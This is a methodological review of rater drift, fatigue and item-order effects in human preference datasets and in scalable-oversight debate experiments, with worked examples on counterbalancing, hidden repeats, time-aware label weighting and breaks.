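To look for drift in a finished dataset, researchers need to know who gave each label and in what order. Timestamps also help, because they show where sessions began and ended. Some small labelling projects publish such details, such as the hate-speech data, which include each tweet's position in its batch. Preference datasets are usually less helpful, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that time on task is rarely available for them.

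### Recent preference datasets

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. At each turn of a conversation, annotators read four answers from a language model and judged which suited them best. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons, and the most active completed 249 conversations.

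Every annotator began with prompts the researchers had prepared and then moved on to their own questions, so comparing the two kinds of prompt also compares earlier work with later work. For instance, if annotators' choices are harder to predict on their own questions, the questions may be more personal, or the annotators may have been getting tired.

Each annotator first did ten training tasks. About 9.4% of these, or roughly one per person, were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed people who failed at least two tests, but if the tests came at random, most annotators saw fewer than two. In the main phase, the researchers asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones. Written reasons can show a loss of effort that clicks can't, for example by getting shorter, but only if the order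 of each person's work is known.

The order of the pairs also matters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people compared answers to their own earlier questions. A language model ranked 100 candidate pairs per person, mainly by how much the two answers differed, and the researchers kept the top 15. If participants saw the pairs in ranked order, the last ones were the hardest to tell apart, so preferences would weaken towards the end even if participants stayed alert.

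Many participants' records also seem incomplete. The study collected 972 first-time judgments from at least 87 people, an average of at most about 11 each. If the missing judgments were mostly from the end of the task, the late judgments came from unusually persistent people. The researchers then dropped 151 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, which may have made the remaining data look steadier.

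The table compares these two datasets with Broukhim and colleagues' text-and-speech experiment and with PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues' record of reading behaviour. "Not stated" means that the answer isn't in the paper's description of data collection, although it might be in the data files.

| Dataset | Work per rater | Limit on a sitting | Order of items | Checks during the main work | Result by position |
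|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Up to 15 pairs | Whole task takes about 30 minutes | Not stated | Attention checks, positions not stated; some repeats after three days | Not stated |
| Broukhim and colleagues | 20 pairs | Fixed number of pairs | Random | No, one check at the start | Yes, scores and time |
| Community Alignment | Median of 67 comparisons | Not stated | Prepared prompts first, own questions later | Written reasons for 28% of choices | Not stated |
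| PreferRead | 10 pairs | Fixed number of pairs | Random | Mouse path recorded for every pair | No |

The datasets with random order would be the easiest to analyse, but their tasks are short, so annotators had little time to tire. The one dataset with long tasks has a fixed order. Community Alignment is better suited to detecting a decline in label quality, because some of its annotators did hundreds of comparisons and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. With the order in which each annotator worked, researchers could test whether annotators agree less with others on later prompts.

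Older datasets differ in how much information they include about individual raters. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of AI answers, originally contained only the average score from five annotators. An update added the individual scores, which show how much annotators disagree about an answer. To measure drift, researchers must also link each annotator's scores and put them in order.

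PRISM links ratings to individual people, which let Ghafouri and colleagues find raters who contradicted themselves. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data contain aggregated preferences instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that 115 people contributed to them, but 28 did most of the work. If those 28 had done all of it in equal shares, each would have supplied about 3.6% of the choices. A change in one person's habits could affect a noticeable part of the dataset, and outside researchers can't find it without knowing who made each choice.

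### Judges of AI debates

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In many experiments, judges choose between two answers after reading a debate in which each debater defends one of them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judges' task resembles preference rating because they read long texts and pick an answer. But one answer is correct, so researchers can measure accuracy directly.

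*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early oversight experiment without debates, in which participants could question a chatbot while they answered exam and reading-comprehension questions. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts.

Three later studies compared debate with consultancy and had each judge do many sessions: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Two studies from 2026 gave each judge a single debate or consultancy: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI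 Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

| Study | Judgments per person | Order of the methods | Learning or fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 100 with AI help, 100 without | Help always first | Compared the two halves of the assisted work |
| Michael and colleagues | About 22 on average | Debates from February, consultancies from June | Model adjusts for judge, not date |
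| Khan and colleagues | 47 in the test phase, after weeks of earlier rounds | Both methods in the same four weeks | Withheld feedback to limit learning |
| Rahman and colleagues | 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates on average | Consultancy always first | Not stated |
| Carro and colleagues | 1 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | 1 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

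### How order can favour one method

Suppose that debate and consultancy are equally good, and that each judge does ten consultancies followed by ten debates. The average consultancy comes at position 5.5 and the average debate at position 15.5, ten sessions later. If judges improve with practice by half a percentage point per session, debate scores five points higher. If they instead get tired and lose 0.3 points per session, debate scores three points lower.

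Having half the judges start with debates and half with consultancies cancels out differences due to order only if each method has the same effect on the one that follows. Judges who start with debates might learn to ask what an opponent would say, which makes them four points more accurate in later consultancies, while judges who start with consultancies learn nothing useful for debates. Consultancy's average accuracy would then be two points too high despite the balanced order. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the first method each judge used, but they lose half their data.

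Practice is a realistic concern here because judges have to work out when to trust an AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people supervising AI and emphasises that judges are hard to help when they know the system is usually right. Participants in the sandwiching study learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

### Does order explain the results?

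In the sandwiching study, participants answered 75.4% of exam questions correctly with the chatbot's help and 57.2% without it. On reading questions, they scored 76.8% with help and 48.6% without. They answered the unassisted questions later and saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues point out that learning would have raised the unassisted scores and so made the chatbot look less useful. But fatigue or boredom would have had the opposite effect.

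A comparison of the first and second halves of the assisted work, done to check for learning, showed an average gain of 0.7 points. Eight people answered 50 questions in each half, so the margin of error is about six points either way. Even a loss of five points every 50 questions, close to the worst case, would add up to only about ten points from one condition to the other, well short of the 18-point gap on exam questions and the 28-point gap on reading.

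Steady fatigue therefore can't explain the whole benefit of the chatbot. A sudden loss of motivation might explain more of it. Participants were paid for their time and got no direct reward for correct answers, so some may have tried less hard once the chatbot was gone. Comparing the first and second halves of the assisted work can't detect this later drop in effort. Having half the participants start without the chatbot would have balanced the order.

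The results of Rahman and colleagues are harder to interpret because the debate judges were both more experienced and more carefully selected than the consultancy judges. Judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. Sixty-eight people did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and argued their reasons well.

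Selection alone probably can't explain the gap. If all 68 did equal numbers of consultancies, the 17 who left would have had to be right only about 30% of the time for the others to reach 70% in consultancy, and 30% is worse than guessing on true-or-false claims.

Practice is a more plausible explanation. Based on average session counts, the typical debate came nearly eight sessions after the typical consultancy, so a gain of 1.3 points per session would produce the whole difference. Before seeing any arguments, judges were only slightly more accurate in the debate phase (63.2%) than in the consultancy phase (61.4%), but they may still have become better at questioning the AI. The researchers could check whether each judge's accuracy rose from the first debate to the last, and compare the 51 judges' debates with their own consultancies.

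Michael and colleagues started debate and consultancy in the opposite order, adding consultancy four months after they began collecting debates. With human debaters, judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. Practice should have helped consultancy, yet debate was still ahead by about as much as in the COVID-19 study. If order effects were similar in the two studies, they can't have produced debate's lead in both.

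The two studies aren't fully comparable, however. When Michael and colleagues used AI debaters, which they introduced only in July, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The researchers suggest that the earlier gap, seen with human debaters, disappeared because the AI debaters argued badly and repeated quotations they had already used. This is more likely than the earlier gap having come from timing, although the AI debates and consultancies did take place over the same months. The human result is only just significant (p = 0.0487) after adjusting for differences between judges, and the true difference would no longer be significant if judges had become slightly bored by summer.

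Khan and colleagues provide a better comparison. Their 21 judges used both methods in the same four-week test phase, without feedback, and debate was significantly more accurate. In the preceding weeks, the judges had already made 2,362 judgments, or about 112 each if they shared the work equally. Accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments. A large decline with time on the task would probably have shown up in those figures, although the questions and AI models also changed. The comparison with the baseline in which judges saw no arguments is weaker, because that baseline was run in January, three weeks after the test phase began, and used different questions.

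When each person judges only one debate, practice and fatigue across sessions cannot affect the results. Carro and colleagues used this design to prevent one debate from influencing the next. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The groups started at different levels, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* uses the same approach, with a planned sample of 400 people.

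Collecting one judgment per person requires many more participants. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for 507 judgments, whereas Khan and colleagues got 953 from 21 people. This design also can't show how well a method works for people who supervise AI full-time. If debates are more tiring to read than consultancies, debate could be better for the first ten cases of the day and worse for the last ten.

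### A study that measured its own drift

Zamaraeva and colleagues built a check for drift into their study of "rather than" as annoying phrasing in scientific papers. The two annotators worked in separate random orders, and the 80 hidden repeats were split evenly between two batches. Both gave most of the repeats the same label as before.

The second annotator called 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The difference is borderline, at about two standard errors. The hidden repeats couldn't detect a change between batches because both copies of each item were in the same batch. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have shown whether the annotator had become stricter or had received more annoying examples.

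The first annotator's rate was almost the same in the two batches, but they reported that reading many examples and forming ideas about them had made them more discerning. In a later set of examples, they found 17.9% of the 2026 uses annoying, up from 11.5% in the main study. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

The researchers analysed the first batch of labels before the second batch was labelled, which could have influenced the second, so they repeated their main analyses within each batch. The uses that the first annotator labelled annoying were harsher about the rejected option than those labelled legitimate, by about the same amount in both batches. But annoyance was linked to sentences with "we" as the subject only in the second batch, where 41% of the annoying uses had such a subject, compared with 13% of the legitimate ones. In the first batch, the figures were 17%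 and 12%. Combining the batches would have made this link look like a stable preference.

Developers could do something similar with preference data by training one reward model on raters' early choices and another on their late ones. If the second model rewarded length more, raters might have started to use length as a shortcut. Raters could also become more sensitive to a fault, as the first annotator did. A rater who sees a stock phrase once may like it, but one who has read it in 50 answers may start to reject it. Without the order of the labels, developers can't tell which of these preferences they are training on.

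### Random order, session limits and repeats

Showing each rater the items in a separate random order is the easiest control to add, and it makes the others easier to interpret. It keeps the labels made late in a session from all falling on the same items, though it doesn't improve those labels. Developers also have to save the order. A sequence number and the time since the rater's last break would be enough for most analyses. Exact clock times would let analysts correct for the time of day, but they might help someone identify the rater.

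Item order needs to vary even when the judges are AI models. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three language models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

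Part of this gap would arise even if each decision depended only on the proposal, because once a good proposal has come up, the remaining 29 are slightly weaker on average. That effect is at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, while the gap is 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9), so the previous decision seems to have influenced the judge. A developer who gave an AI judge every batch in the same order would build that influence into the labels, as would happen with people.

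A limit on session length protects against the worst late labels, but choosing the limit requires data on how quality changes with time on task. A limit that is too low wastes practised raters and forces the project to recruit more people. Session limits also cover only one project. Someone on Prolific could start a 30-minute task after four hours of other surveys, so a rater may already be tired at the first item in the data. Asking raters how long they have already worked that day would help a little.

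Hidden repeats require more labeling. Zamaraeva and colleagues added 80 repeats to a set of 1,000 items, which gave each annotator 8% more to label. A large preference project could repeat a smaller share of its items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters choose the same side 68% of the time when they see a pair again. If tiredness lowered this to 63%, researchers would need about 1,400 repeated pairs from the start of sessions and 1,400 from the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A project the size of Community Alignment could exceed that by repeating one early pair and one late pair for each annotator, with the same gap before each repeat.

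### Weighting labels by when people gave them

Developers can also try to correct for changes in quality after collecting the labels. When several workers label the same item, developers often give more weight to the more accurate workers. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that earlier models typically treated a worker's labels as equally reliable over time. Their model summarises the worker's past behaviour in a hidden variable and uses it to predict the quality of the next label. It can also skip predictions whose uncertainty is too high, which raises accuracy but leaves some labels without a prediction. On data from real crowdworkers, the model improved both the predictions and the overall quality of the labels.

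The following example shows why timing can matter. A worker is 90% accurate early in a session and 70% accurate late, while two colleagues are always 65% accurate. If everyone makes errors independently on yes/no items, the best weight for a label from someone with accuracy p is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The two colleagues have a weight of 0.62 each, or 1.24 in total. A model that assumes the first worker is 80% accurate throughout the session gives this worker a weight of 1.39, so it always chooses the first worker's label when both colleagues disagree with it. If the model uses a separate weight for each part of the session, it still chooses the first worker's label early on, when that worker's weight is 2.20, but chooses the colleagues' label later, when the weight is 0.85. The colleagues are right in about 60% of these late disagreements.

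A model of how a worker's label quality changes with time on task needs gold items or several labels per item to identify when the worker is doing badly. It will not detect a decline that all the workers share. If everyone sees the items in the same order, a run of difficult items may also look like tiredness.

In preference data, a rater who starts to disagree with others may have become careless or developed a different taste, and the model would give the rater less weight in either case. Hidden repeats would help distinguish these cases, because a careless rater who picks at random will be inconsistent, while a rater with a new taste will keep making the same choice.

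### Do breaks improve the labels or keep people working?

Breaks can keep people working longer, and they can improve the work of those who would have stayed anyway. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* found that short diversions kept more Mechanical Turk workers going in batches that took hours. That helps an employer who wants more labels from trained people, but it doesn't show that the labels were better.

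Keeping more workers can hide a gain in quality. Suppose that, without breaks, 50 of 100 workers reach the third hour and label 90% of items correctly. With breaks, the same 50 label 91% correctly, and another 30 stay who would otherwise have left. If those 30 are 84% accurate, average accuracy in the third hour falls to 88.4%, even though the breaks made the original 50 more accurate as a group.

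Data from people who choose their own breaks are also hard to interpret, because people probably rest when they are already tired. Their work after a break could then look no better than the work of people who never needed one. The Setswana annotators, for example, agreed less and less even as their rests got longer, but deadlines or harder tweets could have caused both changes.

To measure how breaks affect label quality, researchers would have to assign them at random and give everyone the same number of comparisons, with pay that discourages leaving early. In a preference task, they could place hidden repeats before and after the break, and at the same positions for people who work straight through. They should also vary the length of the break, since a two-minute diversion may relieve boredom but do little for someone who has been reading for three hours.
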